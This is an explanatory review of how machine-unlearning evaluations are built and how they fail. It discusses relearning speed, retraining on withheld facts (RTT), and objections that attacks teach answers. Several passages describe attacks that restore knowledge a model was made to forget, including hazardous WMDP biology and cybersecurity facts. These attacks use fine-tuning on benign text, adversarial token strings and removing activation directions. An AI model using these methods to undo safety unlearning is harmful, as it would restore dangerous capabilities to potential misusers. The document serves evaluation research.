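Golatkar and colleagues also proposed methods that add noise mostly to the weights that matter least for classifying the retained pictures. The resulting networks relearned at a speed closer to the reference's, but they were worse at classifying new pictures. After forgetting 100 CIFAR-10 pictures, they got about 20% of new ones wrong, against 15% for the reference, so damage to the networks may explain part of the delay in relearning.

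A threshold ignores most of the curve. Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, add up the error that remains at each of the first $K$ steps:

$$\text{delay} = \sum_{t=0}^{K}\left[\Phi(\theta_t)-\Phi^*\right],$$

where $\Phi(\theta_t)$ is the error on the forget set after $t$ steps and $\Phi^*$ is the error after full training on it. The sum needs no threshold, but it mixes the speed of relearning with the starting point. A model that starts with a larger error gets a higher score even if it then learns just as fast. Tran and Woo prove that, for convex losses, the score can't exceed the starting gap in loss multiplied by a measure of how uneven the curvature is. A method can therefore raise this upper limit merely by driving up the loss on the forget set, as gradient ascent does. Neural networks don't have convex losses, so the theorem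 is only a rough guide.

### Why one curve is not enough

The table gives invented percentage accuracies for models fine-tuned on the forget set. The last two columns give alternative results for the never-taught reference, one for facts that are hard to learn and one for facts that are easy to learn.

| Steps | Original | Unlearned | Reference (hard facts) | Reference (easy facts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
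| 0 | 90 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 10 | 92 | 55 | 31 | 54 |
| 20 | 94 | 82 | 42 | 81 |
| 40 | 96 | 93 | 63 | 93 |
| 80 | 97 | 96 | 84 | 96 |

The unlearned model reaches the 80% threshold in 20 steps. If the facts are hard to learn, the reference model needs 80 steps, four times as many, so the unlearned model probably still held much of the knowledge. If the facts are easy, the reference model also needs 20 steps, and the test gives no sign that any knowledge was left. The original model's curve can't distinguish these cases, because that model had already learned the facts before the fine-tuning. It shows only how high accuracy can go and that the fine-tuning itself does no harm.

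The psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus made the same kind of comparison in the 1880s. He measured how well he remembered a list of nonsense syllables by how much less time he needed to relearn it than to learn it the first time.

For knowledge from pretraining, testers usually have no reference. Deeb and Roger consider this the main weakness of relearning time, since a step count alone can't show whether the knowledge was hidden or removed. Their test, retraining on T (RTT), avoids the problem by measuring accuracy on facts that the retraining left out.

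TOFU allows the full comparison, and *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) includes it. When fine-tuned on the forget set, Llama-2 models unlearned with gradient ascent, NPO or training to say "I don't know" quickly regained their ROUGE scores. A reference model never taught the forget set gained more slowly, and the paper's own method, DareU, fell in between. But the curves show each model's gain from its own starting score. A model that starts out producing gibberish can gain a lot just by writing sentences again, so some of the rapid recovery may not be returning knowledge of TOFU's fictional authors.

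### What the training data contain

If the model is retrained on the forgotten items themselves, the training data contain the answers, and any working model will eventually learn them. The test is then informative only if it compares how fast the model learns them with how fast the reference model does.

Retained items don't contain the forgotten answers, so if training on them brings the knowledge back, that suggests it was only suppressed, as it was in Siddiqui and colleagues' image classifiers. A failure to recover is weaker evidence, because the training may not have changed the weights that hide the knowledge. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) reports that knowledge unlearned with its method, JensUn++, did not return while three language models unlearned further topics. This rules out one kind of accidental recovery but doesn't show that the knowledge was gone.

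If a model recovers the knowledge after training on unrelated text, that is even stronger evidence of suppression, because the text contains no information about the subject. Failure to recover it this way is only weak evidence of removal.

Results from retraining on related text are harder to interpret, because the text may contain the answers. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, pointed out that an earlier test had retrained a model on Harry Potter books that directly answered some of the test questions, and they tried to exclude such answers. In one experiment, they used gradient ascent to make a small model, Phi-1.5, forget ten TOFU authors. They then chose one book by each author and retrained the model only on questions that didn't mention it. When asked to complete a list of one author's books, the model invented the title "Tensor Law" before the retraining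 and gave the correct title, "Le Petit Sultan", afterward. In a similar test, a model recovered the name Hermione Granger after retraining on excerpts that didn't contain it.

These attacks worked more than 70% of the time after light unlearning and less often after heavier unlearning. On TOFU, the success rate fell after about 40 retraining steps, so a tester who looked only at the end of a long run would have underestimated how much knowledge remained in the model.

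Hu and colleagues also retrained unlearned models on public articles about the general background to WMDP questions. In one version, they applied NPO to Zephyr-7B by training only small added matrices. A judge model rated the original model's answers 5.9 out of 10. The rating fell to 1.0 after NPO and rose to 5.1 after retraining. This result is less conclusive than the one with the missing book titles, because unlearning had left some answers garbled and the judge rated their general quality. Part of the rise may therefore come from the model writing coherently again.

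To find out what makes a text effective for retraining, Hu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on lists of first names in which "Anthony" was often followed by "Mark". They made the model forget the lists, then retrained it on fragments that ended at "Anthony" and never included "Mark". When the original lists had contained the pair seven times, the retrained model produced "Mark" after "Anthony" in every test. With three repetitions it did so in 23% of tests, and with one repetition it never did. In a related comparison, retraining on lists of women's names restored the pair in 20% of tests, and retraining on gibberish restored it in 9%. Hu and colleagues conclude that retraining works best on text with a strong link to the forgotten material.

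The BLUR benchmark (2025) seemed to confirm this by ranking training texts by how closely they matched the forgotten subject. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, found a flaw in the comparison. Each model made one pass through its text, so longer texts gave more training steps. The models' scores also rose and fell during training. When the researchers gave every text the same number of steps and took each model's best score, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. For Harry Potter, the placeholder text "Lorem ipsum" worked about as well as text about the books.

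They then tested the effects of subject and sentence form separately. The model had to give the full names of forgotten TOFU authors. One training set contained other questions about those authors, such as where they were born. The other contained questions about the full names of retained authors, in much the same words as the test questions. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, training on the first set recovered none of the forgotten names, but training on the second quickly restored them. This is surprising because the questions in the first set included the names the model had to produce. Guessing can't explain the recovery, because an answer counted only if it had the exact invented name.

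Yoon, Hong and colleagues suggest that the names came back because unlearning had mainly suppressed stock phrases like "The full name of the author is", and had suppressed the names less. Training on the same phrases about someone else made those phrases likely again, and the names followed. To test this, they paraphrased the questions to be forgotten in many ways before unlearning. After 50 unlearning steps on the varied questions, retraining no longer brought the names back. A tester who retrains only on text about the same subject could miss knowledge that similarly worded questions would restore.

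### Why knowledge returns so quickly

One proposed explanation, based on Siddiqui and colleagues' experiments, is that unlearning moves the weights too little. But the direction of the change matters as well as its size. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, use a simple approximation to show why. They treat the loss used for retraining as a quadratic bowl with the original weights at the bottom. Let $e(T)$ be what remains, after $T$ steps, of the unlearning edit along one direction in the space of weights. Then

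$$e(T)=(1-\eta\lambda)^T e(0),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the curvature of the loss in that direction. If $\eta\lambda$ is 0.1, only 0.5% of the edit is left after 50 steps. If it is 0.001, 95% is left. Two edits of the same length can therefore differ enormously in how long they last.

*Distance Is Not Enough* also argues that it matters which weights an edit changes. A large edit can look robust even though it mostly changes weights that matter for retained knowledge, and a small edit can last if it changes the weights most important for the forgotten knowledge.

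Another explanation, like the one that Wang, Deng and colleagues gave for recovery after rounding, is that the unlearned model sits in a sharp minimum, where a small change to the weights can undo the forgetting. Sharpness-aware minimisation looks for a wider minimum by training against the worst small change $\delta$ to the weights:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\rho} L(\theta+\delta).$$

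If sharpness makes models relearn quickly, reducing it should slow relearning. *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2025) reports this effect in image classifiers retrained for one pass on the forgotten pictures. For networks unlearned with random labels, accuracy on those pictures rose by 7.1 points without the sharpness-aware technique and 6.2 points with it. Across several unlearning methods and three learning rates, the technique reduced the rise in 17 of 18 comparisons, though often only slightly.

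In language models, a wide minimum may help keep knowledge from returning, but it isn't enough by itself. Xiao and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on WMDP's cybersecurity questions using RTT, which measures how much knowledge returns, not how fast. After NPO, retraining brought accuracy back to 57.1%, and adding sharpness-aware training, which seeks a wide minimum, made almost no difference (57.7%). Sharpness-aware training helped much more when added to a combination of MLP Breaking, which disrupts the outputs of the MLP layers, and CIR, which filters the weight updates. It lowered accuracy after retraining from 37.2% to 28.5%.

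Xiao and colleagues favour a third explanation, based on the directions in which a model's internal activations vary. They ran PCA on the outputs of the MLP layers for forget-set text. A few dominant components accounted for most of the variation, and a long tail of minor components accounted for the rest. Unlearning mainly changed the dominant ones. To see how much of each change retraining reversed, they compared the activations before unlearning ($h_o$), after unlearning ($h_u$) and after retraining ($h_r$) along each component $v_k$:

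$$\text{recovery}_k=\frac{(h_u-h_r)\cdot v_k}{(h_u-h_o)\cdot v_k}.$$

A value of 1 means retraining completely reversed the change. Dominant components often scored above 0.9, while minor components scored much lower. In theory, recovery after $T$ steps should be about $1-e^{-c\sigma_k^2T}$, where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along the component and $c$ is a constant. By the time retraining has reversed 90% of the change along one component, it should have reversed only 2.3% along a component with a hundredth of the variance. The derivation assumes the weights move little and the retraining text has the same dominant components as the forgotten text.

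This predicts that knowledge will return less easily if unlearning changes the minor components. Xiao and colleagues tested this with MCU, a method that removes the dominant components before computing the unlearning loss. Adding MCU to MLP Breaking with CIR lowered accuracy after retraining from 37.2% to 31.6% on the cybersecurity questions. Removing the same number of middle components instead gave 36.9%, and removing random ones gave 37.6%, so the choice of components seems to matter. But adding MCU to plain RMU lowered accuracy only from 54.6% to 53.9%, and on these questions sharpness-aware training lowered accuracy more than MCU did when each was added to MLP Breaking with CIR. The dominant components are therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

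### Slow relearning without removal

A badly damaged model may relearn slowly because it learns everything slowly. In an extreme example from *UNO*, Mandal and Gottwald (2025) took a small image generator trained on handwritten digits and made it forget the digit 1. They then retrained it on 20 pictures of 1s for 50 steps and counted how many of its images were 1s. When they had used gradient ascent for the forgetting, the number didn't rise at all. But the model's images were already unrecognisable before the retraining. Their FID, a measure of how much generated images differ from real ones, had risen from 20.7 to 612.

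Tran and Woo saw a milder form of this in image classifiers. The method SalUn scored high on relearning delay, but in one test it had cut accuracy on retained training images to 57%, compared with 93% for the reference.

A poorly chosen learning rate can hide differences between models. Even a model with intact knowledge barely changes if the rate is too low, while retraining at too high a rate may damage the model. Tran and Woo tried three learning rates over a hundredfold range. The ranking of methods mostly held, but when the task was to forget whole categories, low rates produced such similar scores that the methods were hard to tell apart.

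The training algorithm matters too. Tran and Woo designed their method to delay relearning under ordinary gradient descent, but the image generator Stable Diffusion needs a different algorithm, Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight. On Stable Diffusion, adding their method to SalUn lowered the delay score from 530 to 507, so the model relearned slightly faster. Its images of unrelated subjects also improved, and a less damaged model may learn more easily.

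A defence can also slow relearning by interfering with training while leaving the knowledge in place. Deeb and Roger note that relearning time is a poor test of methods designed to make fine-tuning slower or harder, such as tamper-resistant training.

Results can be confusing even with a reference for comparison. Mandal and Gottwald gave the same short retraining to generators unlearned with their method, UNO, and to reference generators that had never seen the forgotten category. On handwritten digits, the UNO model gained only 27% as many 1s, the forgotten category, as the reference did. On CelebA, a set of photographs of faces, the forgotten category was male faces, and the UNO model gained 136% as many. Each measurement used 128 generated images, so the published ratios fit gains of 30 images against 111 for the digits and 95 against 70 for the faces. These gaps are too large to be sampling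 noise in the images, but each result comes from a single training run, and another run might have turned out differently.

Mandal and Gottwald reasonably interpret the result on faces as a sign of leftover knowledge. They also interpret the slow relearning of digits as a sign of successful unlearning, which is more doubtful. The reference model had no knowledge of the digit, so learning it more slowly than the reference can't show more complete removal. Something else must have made the digit harder to learn. Unlearning may have pushed the model away from producing 1s, which would itself be a trace of the deleted data.

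### Equal forgetting and equal damage

Papers often rank methods by how much accuracy rises after retraining, which favors methods that forget less to begin with. The table gives results from Xiao and colleagues for MLP Breaking with CIR on WMDP's cybersecurity questions, with and without MCU. For the matched comparison, they saved copies of the models throughout unlearning, retrained each copy, and chose two that had nearly the same accuracy before retraining.

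| Comparison | Before retraining | After retraining | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main, without MCU | 20.2% | 37.2% | 17.0 |
| Main, with MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 5.7 |
| Matched, without MCU | 23.6% | 38.9% | 15.3 |
| Matched, with MCU | 23.9% | 32.6% | 8.7 |

In the main comparison, accuracy rose 11.3 points less with MCU than without it. About half of that difference comes from weaker forgetting, since the model with MCU started 5.7 points higher and finished 5.6 points lower. The model without MCU also started below the 25% expected from guessing, so the first few points of its recovery may show only that it had stopped avoiding the correct answer. When the models started at equal accuracy, the one with MCU still finished 6.3 points lower, which is better evidence that the method helps.

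Comparisons also need to account for damage to the model's other abilities. On WMDP's biology questions, adding sharpness-aware training to gradient ascent lowered accuracy after retraining from 69.0% to 62.4%. But it also lowered the unlearned model's score on MMLU, a general exam, from 56.1% to 53.5%, so some of the apparent resistance to retraining could be damage. For this reason, Xiao and colleagues also chose models with similar loss on ordinary Wikipedia text for their matched comparison. This may still miss damage to harmless knowledge close to the forgotten subject.

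Deeb and Roger's main results include only unlearned models that lost at most 5% of the original model's accuracy on retained material. They retrained each model at several learning rates and reported the result from the rate that recovered the most knowledge. This makes a method less likely to look robust only because the tester chose a poor learning rate.

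## Recovering withheld facts, and whether the test teaches them

In retraining on T (RTT), Deeb and Roger train the unlearned model on some of the forgotten facts and test it on the rest. If the training data don't help anyone guess the withheld facts and the model still gets them right, the answers must have been in its weights.

### Splitting the facts

The test needs a set of independent facts that the model knows and should forget. Someone with all but one of these facts and the rest of the training data should have no realistic way to guess the last. Knowing that Pac-Man came out in 1980, for example, doesn't help anyone work out when Juan Carlos I became King of Spain. The tester divides the facts into two groups, T and V, and applies unlearning to both. An attacker then gets the unlearned weights and the facts in T, and tries to recover the facts in V.

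T helps the attacker because the unlearning method treated both groups alike. If the method only taught the model to avoid a certain kind of answer, training on T should weaken that habit, and the answers in V should return too. Deeb and Roger describe the best possible unlearning method as

$$U^*=\arg\min_U\;\max_{\text{Attack}}\;\mathbb{E}_{(V,T)}\Big[\text{Accuracy}_V\big(\text{Attack}_T(U_{T\cup V}(\theta))\big)\Big].$$

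Here $\theta$ stands for the original weights, $U_{T\cup V}$ for unlearning applied to all the facts, and $\text{Attack}_T$ for an attack, such as RTT, that uses only T. The attacker looks for the attack with the highest accuracy on V, averaged over different splits, and the developer looks for the unlearning method that makes this highest accuracy as low as possible.

Deeb and Roger built four datasets. They divided each into five parts of 157 multiple-choice questions, using four parts (628 questions) as T and one as V.

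| Dataset | Content | Source of the model's knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Years | Events of the 20th century and their dates | Pretraining |
| MMLU | General exam questions, with T and V from different subjects | Pretraining |
| WMDP-Deduped | WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions, filtered for overlap | Pretraining |
| Random Birthdays | Randomly generated names and birth years | Fine-tuning |

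WMDP needed the most work, because many of its questions overlap. Two, for instance, are about the purpose of the same program in a 2014 Jeep Cherokee. If one were in T and the other in V, retraining on T would teach the model the answer to the one in V. Deeb and Roger removed close pairs and questions that test a skill, leaving 785 of the 3,260 questions. They filtered so strictly that most of the discarded questions were probably fine.

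They tested gradient difference, RMU and a method that trains the model on false answers, mostly on Llama 3 8B. They ran the unlearning on plain sentences that GPT-4o had written from the questions, but retrained and tested in multiple-choice format, since unlearning is supposed to remove a fact however someone asks about it. Each result is the best score across several learning rates and numbers of passes through the data, averaged over two choices of V, with a margin of error of at most 5.5 percentage points.

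### What came back

Deeb and Roger summarise each result as a recovery rate:

$$\text{recovery rate}=\frac{\text{accuracy on }V\text{ of the unlearned model after RTT}}{\text{accuracy on }V\text{ of the original model after RTT}}.$$

The original model gets the same retraining, so merely getting used to the question format doesn't count as recovery. For all three sets of pretrained facts and all three methods, the recovery rate was at least 88%. The methods might have removed more without the 5% limit on damage to retained knowledge. But on Years, RTT still restored most of the accuracy when RMU was strong enough to cut accuracy on retained questions to 25%, the level of guessing. RTT also restored most of the lost accuracy in the RMU model that Li and colleagues published.

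The birthdays gave a different result. The recovery rate was high after RMU but below 35% after gradient difference and after training on false answers. Deeb and Roger suggest that fine-tuning changes a model superficially, so it is easier to reverse. This result makes them cautious about benchmarks that rely on fine-tuned facts, such as TOFU, though only one of the four datasets uses such facts.

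RTT could also have missed birthdays that were still in the model, but two results make this less likely. RTT's recovery rate was high on the same birthdays after unlearning with RMU. Deeb and Roger also tested RTT on a model they had built to hide birthdays, by restricting the unlearning to layers that had not learned them. The model could still give other people's birthdays, so the hiding had to be specific to each person. Its accuracy on the hidden birthdays had fallen from 98% to 35%, and RTT quickly raised it to 83%.

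These accuracies can be converted into the bits of Deeb and Roger's definition of removal. If all four options are equally likely and a procedure picks the right one with probability $p$, Fano's inequality gives a lower limit on the information about each answer:

$$I\ge 2-h(p)-(1-p)\log_2 3,\qquad h(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

An accuracy of 35% implies that the model has at least 0.04 of the 2 bits of information, and 83% implies at least 1.07. Retraining on other people's birthdays cannot have supplied the difference, so the weights still contained at least half of the information when the model seemed to have lost nearly all of it.

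The test is sensitive to errors in its data. In an early version of the study, a few names in Random Birthdays appeared more than once, with different birthdays, and RTT recovered the birthdays after every unlearning method. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, Deeb and Roger replaced them, and most of the recovery after gradient difference and after training on false answers disappeared. They don't explain why a few duplicates had such a large effect. A name that appeared in both T and V would have had a different birthday in each, so the duplicates didn't simply give away the answers.

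### A recovery rate of 30% can mean nothing came back

The recovery rate doesn't subtract correct guesses. Dividing the 25% that a guessing model scores by the original model's accuracy gives a number well above zero. One correction is to subtract the guessing level $c$ from both accuracies:

$$\text{corrected rate}=\frac{A_{\text{unlearned}}-c}{A_{\text{original}}-c}.$$

The table uses invented accuracies and a guessing level of 25%.

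| Original after RTT | Unlearned after RTT | Recovery rate | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 25% | 29% | 0% |
| 50% | 25% | 50% | 0% |
| 95% | 33% | 35% | 11% |
| 60% | 53% | 88% | 80% |

The unlearned model performs at chance in the first two rows. Its recovery rate is higher in the second only because the original model scored lower there, so recovery rates from different datasets aren't comparable.

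Deeb and Roger measured the guessing level for the birthdays by running RTT on a model that had never seen any of them. Its best accuracy was 31.2%, or 49 correct answers out of 157. Guessing gives 39 on average, and ten extra is not surprising for the best of many attempts. The original model can't have scored above 100%, so a recovery rate below 35% means that the unlearned model scored below 35%. This is less than four points above the never-taught model's best score and within the margin of error. Gradient difference and training on false answers may therefore have removed nearly all the information about the birthdays that RTT can detect.

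The result for pretrained facts still holds after the correction. The last row shows that a recovery rate of 88% means most of the knowledge returned, even if the original model scored only 60%. Xiao and colleagues report accuracy on V directly in their own RTT experiments, rather than the ratio.

### The objection that the test supplies the answers

In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025), Feng, Xu and colleagues argue that many tests of this kind prove less than researchers suppose, because an attack can add new information to a model. If an attack recovers a fact, they argue, the model may have partly learned it during the attack.

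Feng and colleagues' evidence on retraining comes from TOFU. They wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about its invented authors, ten per author, and fine-tuned Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 of them. Microsoft released Phi-1.5 before TOFU existed, so the model couldn't have already learned about these authors. Yet training on some questions raised its accuracy on the others to about 60%. They conclude that TOFU contains spurious correlations, and that a model can learn something about forgotten authors from retained ones.

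This is a serious problem for any test that retrains on TOFU's retained authors and measures multiple-choice accuracy on the forgotten ones. GPT-4 wrote all the biographies, and patterns in its writing may make the right options recognisable. Phi-1.5 was right close to half the time before the fine-tuning, which suggests the options contained hints. But part of the improvement may have come from training on the multiple-choice format, which a small model could need. Training Phi-1.5 on multiple-choice questions about another subject would have measured that effect.

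The objection applies less to Random Birthdays, because Deeb and Roger tested for this kind of leak and a model never taught the facts reached only 31.2%. It also can't explain a result from Yoon, Hong and colleagues. When they trained a model on the names of retained TOFU authors, the exact names of forgotten ones returned, and an invented name can't be inferred from regularities in the biographies.

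Feng and colleagues' other main target is an attack that doesn't change the model's weights. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, searched for a string of tokens that would disable unlearning when placed before any WMDP biology question. The strings they found read as nonsense, but the best one raised an RMU model's accuracy from 29.9% to 53.9%.

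Feng and colleagues ask whether such a string could simply contain the answers. An answer to a four-option question takes $\log_2 4=2$ bits. For about 1,300 questions and 55% accuracy, they estimate that the string would need

$$1300\times 2\times 0.55\approx 1430\text{ bits}.$$

The string has 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000, so it can hold about

$$100\times\log_2 32{,}000\approx 1500\text{ bits}.$$

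They infer that the string may already contain enough information to produce the right answers, and that nobody can tell whether it revived old knowledge or added new.

### Where the answers could have come from

The estimate of 1,430 bits is too high, because a model can get a quarter of the questions right by guessing. By Fano's inequality, 55% accuracy requires only about 0.29 bits per question, or 380 bits in all. The string can hold about four times that much.

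But a string with room for the answers doesn't necessarily contain them. Łucki and colleagues used only six questions in their search, and the correct letters for six questions amount to 12 bits. With the string, the model answered about 300 more questions correctly, and nearly all of them weren't used in the search. To teach the model those answers, the string would have had to encode information that wasn't available to the search, in a code the model could decode without training.

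The only other possible source of the answers was the original model, which can answer many of the questions. Łucki and colleagues used it to guide their search, rewarding strings that made the unlearned model's hidden states resemble the original's. But the search ran the original only on the six questions, and its hidden states on those are very unlikely to have revealed the answers to hundreds of unrelated ones.

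RTT shows that capacity matters little. The 628 correct options in T amount to 1,256 bits, four times the 314 bits needed to list the answers to V. Yet after training on T, the model that had never seen the birthdays did barely better than guessing on V, because none of those bits were about V.

Feng and colleagues support their estimate with an experiment. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on WMDP's biology questions until it overfitted them, then used seven of the questions to search for a string that worked on the overfitted model. When they placed this string before the questions, the accuracy of the original model, without the fine-tuning, rose from 39.9% to 53.8%.

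The experiment shows that a string can greatly raise the score of a model that has not undergone unlearning, so higher accuracy under this kind of attack does not directly measure suppressed knowledge. Some of the rise that Łucki and colleagues saw may likewise come from the model using general biology better to rule out options, which a model without the hazardous facts could also do.

The experiment doesn't show that the string carried the answers from one model to the other. The ordinary Llama gained about 177 correct answers, but the search used only seven questions. The ordinary Llama may have contained more knowledge of biology than its 39.9% score reflected, and the string may have helped it with the lettered format. Feng and colleagues could have checked this by searching for a string on the ordinary Llama. If that string had worked equally well, the overfitting would have contributed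 nothing.

An even better check would be to overfit the model on shuffled answers, which no model could know from its general training. If a string found with seven of the questions made the ordinary Llama choose the shuffled answers to the others, the string would have taught it those answers. Without that result, it is more plausible that the string elicits knowledge the model already has.

### Attacks that limit what the model can learn

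The best reply to the objection is to make sure that an attack has no access to the answers. Łucki and colleagues fine-tuned the RMU model on ten texts from the retain set, which is about general biology and doesn't overlap with the forget set. Accuracy on the hazardous questions rose from 29.9% to 61.6%, close to the original model's 64.4%. Ten general texts can't have taught the model the answers to about 400 specialised questions. (Feng and colleagues attribute a similar figure, 62.4%, to five texts from the retain set, but those five came from the forget set.)

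Łucki and colleagues also recovered answers without fine-tuning or using the original model. They compared the unlearned model's hidden states on hazardous prompts and on Wikipedia text, and removed the direction that separated the two. The RMU model then scored 52.5%. This procedure used no correct answers, so any facts it recovered were already in the unlearned weights.

In *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), fine-tuning on WMDP's cybersecurity texts restored forgotten biology knowledge, and fine-tuning on its biology texts restored forgotten cybersecurity knowledge. General Wikipedia text restored neither. The retraining text thus seems to need something in common with the material that triggers the suppression, but it doesn't need to contain the answers.

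Benchmark designers can build the same precaution into their data. *BLUR* (2025) retrains models on texts that lack the information needed to answer its test questions, and it leaves TOFU out of its relearning tests. Feng and colleagues recommend that testers state an "injection budget", a limit on how much information an attack may add. Their estimate shows that this budget should not simply count the bits a prompt can hold. A more useful limit would count the information about the test answers available to the attack. For the string attack, that amount would be close to zero once the tester set aside the six questions used in the search.

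Another control is to give the attacker some of the forgotten answers and see whether the others return. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) did this with its own unlearning method, JensUn. On one topic, the unlearned model initially answered none of 20 questions correctly, and retraining it on part of the forget set recovered little beyond the answers supplied. Retraining on some facts therefore doesn't automatically recover others, though 20 questions are a small sample. One of the models in the paper reached 58% after retraining on material outside the forget set, so the knowledge was sometimes easier to recover.

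Even when the attacker's data is controlled, a model may be able to infer an answer from other facts it knows. In Deeb and Roger's Years dataset, the options for Juan Carlos's accession are 1971, 1973, 1975 and 1978. He became king when Francisco Franco died, so a model that had forgotten the accession but still knew Franco died in 1975 could work out the answer, and retraining might encourage it to do so. The weights would still contain the information, so the fact would correctly fail the removal test. But the failure would not show that unlearning had hidden that particular fact. For pretrained knowledge, there is also no model that was never taught the facts to use as a comparison for measuring how often this happens.

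### Choosing a letter and writing the answer

Feng and colleagues' objection about answer formats is stronger. They repeated the string attack on the RMU model and scored the model in two ways: by whether the answer letter it rated most probable was correct, and by whether it wrote the right answer.

| Model | By letter | By generated text |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.4% | 59.7% |
| RMU | 29.9% | 10.6% |
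| RMU with the string | 53.9% | 26.3% |

The string restored 70% of the accuracy that RMU had removed when the model answered by letter, and 32% when it wrote out the answer. Feng and colleagues describe the effect on written answers as small, but accuracy more than doubled, to 26.3%. That result shouldn't be mistaken for guessing, because the 25% expected from choosing among four letters doesn't apply when the model has to write the answer.

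The way RMU works probably explains much of the gap. When Łucki and colleagues asked an RMU model how to protect oneself from bacteria, it began with sensible advice about washing hands, misspelled "sanitizer" and then broke down into fragments. They suggest that the disruption builds up as the model writes, since each hazardous word triggers more of it. An answer letter takes only one token, so the model can produce it before much disruption has built up. They also found that strings that made the model fluent often produced wrong answers, and that the strings with the highest letter accuracy didn't always restore fluent writing.

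The format also matters when testers retrain a model. After fine-tuning on retained texts, RMU and NPO models regained most of their accuracy when scored on the answer letter they chose. When Feng and colleagues compared the probabilities of the full answer texts, the models recovered less, especially those unlearned with NPO. Retraining also tended to need fewer examples when its format matched the one used for unlearning. But the two models compared had been unlearned with different methods as well as in different formats, so the cause isn't certain.

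In another experiment, a test really could supply the answers. Feng and colleagues adapted the adversarial compression ratio, a measure of memorisation. For a text $y$, it is

$$\text{ACR}=\frac{|y|}{|x^*|},$$

where $x^*$ is the shortest prompt that makes the model produce $y$, and both lengths are in tokens. A high ratio suggests that the text was already in the model, because a short prompt has little room to contain a long text. Feng and colleagues searched for a separate short string for each of 100 WMDP biology questions and counted how often one could produce the correct answer.

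| What the string had to achieve | Original | RMU | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct letter beats the other three | 98% | 93% | 86% |
| The correct letter beats every other token | 90% | 42% | 47% |
| The model writes the correct answer | 31% | 25% | 43% |

Here, the search was given the correct answer to every question it was scored on. A letter takes only 2 bits, which one token can convey, so the 93% for RMU is hardly evidence of knowledge. A model that had never learned any biology might do nearly as well. In the last row, the answers seem easier to produce after NPO than in the original model, though with 100 questions the difference could be chance. These results support Feng and colleagues' warning that the format can change which method looks best.

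Whether a test should use multiple-choice or written answers depends on its purpose. Reliably choosing the right letter is enough to show that the weights still contain a fact, provided the attack didn't teach the model that fact. RTT tests for this, so its multiple-choice format isn't a flaw. But someone trying to misuse a model usually needs explanations, and a model that can only pick the right option from a list is less useful to them. An RTT score doesn't show how well the retrained model could explain the facts it recovered.

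### Skills, and facts hidden one by one

Deeb and Roger acknowledge that RTT can't test skills. Some of the WMDP questions they discarded ask which input would make a short piece of code return a given value. A model trained on such questions in T might get better at those in V even if unlearning had removed the skill completely. Their recovery rate of at least 88% therefore applies to separate facts about biology and cybersecurity, not to skills. Feng and colleagues' experiments also score individual questions, so they don't test skills either.

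RTT can also miss facts that a model hides separately. It works when the same mechanism suppresses both T and V, because undoing it for T then undoes it for V. Deeb and Roger expect RTT to fail if the model hides each fact in a different part of the network, such as a different layer. Their test with hidden birthdays was harder for RTT than usual, since the model had to hide some people's birthdays and keep others'. But a single training run hid all of the hidden birthdays, so the hiding may still have relied on a common mechanism.

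If each fact were withheld by its own mechanism, training on 628 of them might leave accuracy on the other 157 at chance, as if the model had forgotten them. Limiting what an attack can teach would not help here. A stricter limit makes a test less likely to count newly taught facts as recovered, but more likely to miss a fact that can be recovered only by training on its own answer.

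## Checking the tests on models whose knowledge is known

Researchers can check a test for forgetting by building one model that certainly holds a fact and another that certainly lacks it, then seeing whether the test can distinguish them. Deeb and Roger did something similar when they hid birthdays in a model and found that RTT recovered them. Later studies have compared many tests this way.

### Taught and untaught models

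In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) trained 60 copies of a small Llama model, teaching half of them the facts in TOFU's largest forget set. They varied the training text so that a metric could not succeed just by detecting familiar wording. Some of the taught models learned the facts from paraphrased answers or long biographies, while some of the untaught ones were trained on wrong answers to the same questions or on biographies of celebrities. A metric's faithfulness is its AUROC for telling the two groups apart.

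They also scored each metric for robustness. They took unlearned models that had kept at least 80% of their general utility and that the metric classed as having forgotten, and trained them on the forget set for one pass. They gave a never-taught reference the same training. If $m$ is the metric's value, the relearning score is

$$R=\min\left(\frac{m_{\text{ref}}^{\text{after}}-m_{\text{ref}}^{\text{before}}}{m_{\text{unl}}^{\text{after}}-m_{\text{unl}}^{\text{before}}},\;1\right).$$

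Suppose the metric rises from 0.1 to 0.3 in the reference model and from 0.1 to 0.5 in the unlearned model. $R$ is then 0.5. Because the metric rose twice as much in the unlearned model, Dorna and colleagues infer that it had failed to detect knowledge that was still there.

A similar score covers 4-bit rounding, which adds no knowledge. It is the metric's value before rounding divided by its value after, with a maximum of 1. (The paper prints this fraction upside down, which would reward the metrics it means to penalise.)

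| Metric | Faithfulness | Rounding | Relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 |
| Membership inference (Min-K) | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Answer probability | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 |
| Probability of a paraphrased answer | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 |

Membership inference uses a model's confidence in a text to guess whether the text was in the model's training data. Extraction strength measures how little of an answer the tester must supply before the model completes the rest correctly. If the model needs the first 4 tokens of a 14-token answer, its extraction strength is 1 − 4/14, or 0.71. Extraction strength had the best overall score of the 12 metrics.

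The faithfulness column is based on known facts about the models, while the relearning column depends on the assumption that fast relearning reveals leftover knowledge, because nobody knew what the unlearned models still contained. Each metric was also tested on a different set of models, because the models were selected partly by using that metric.

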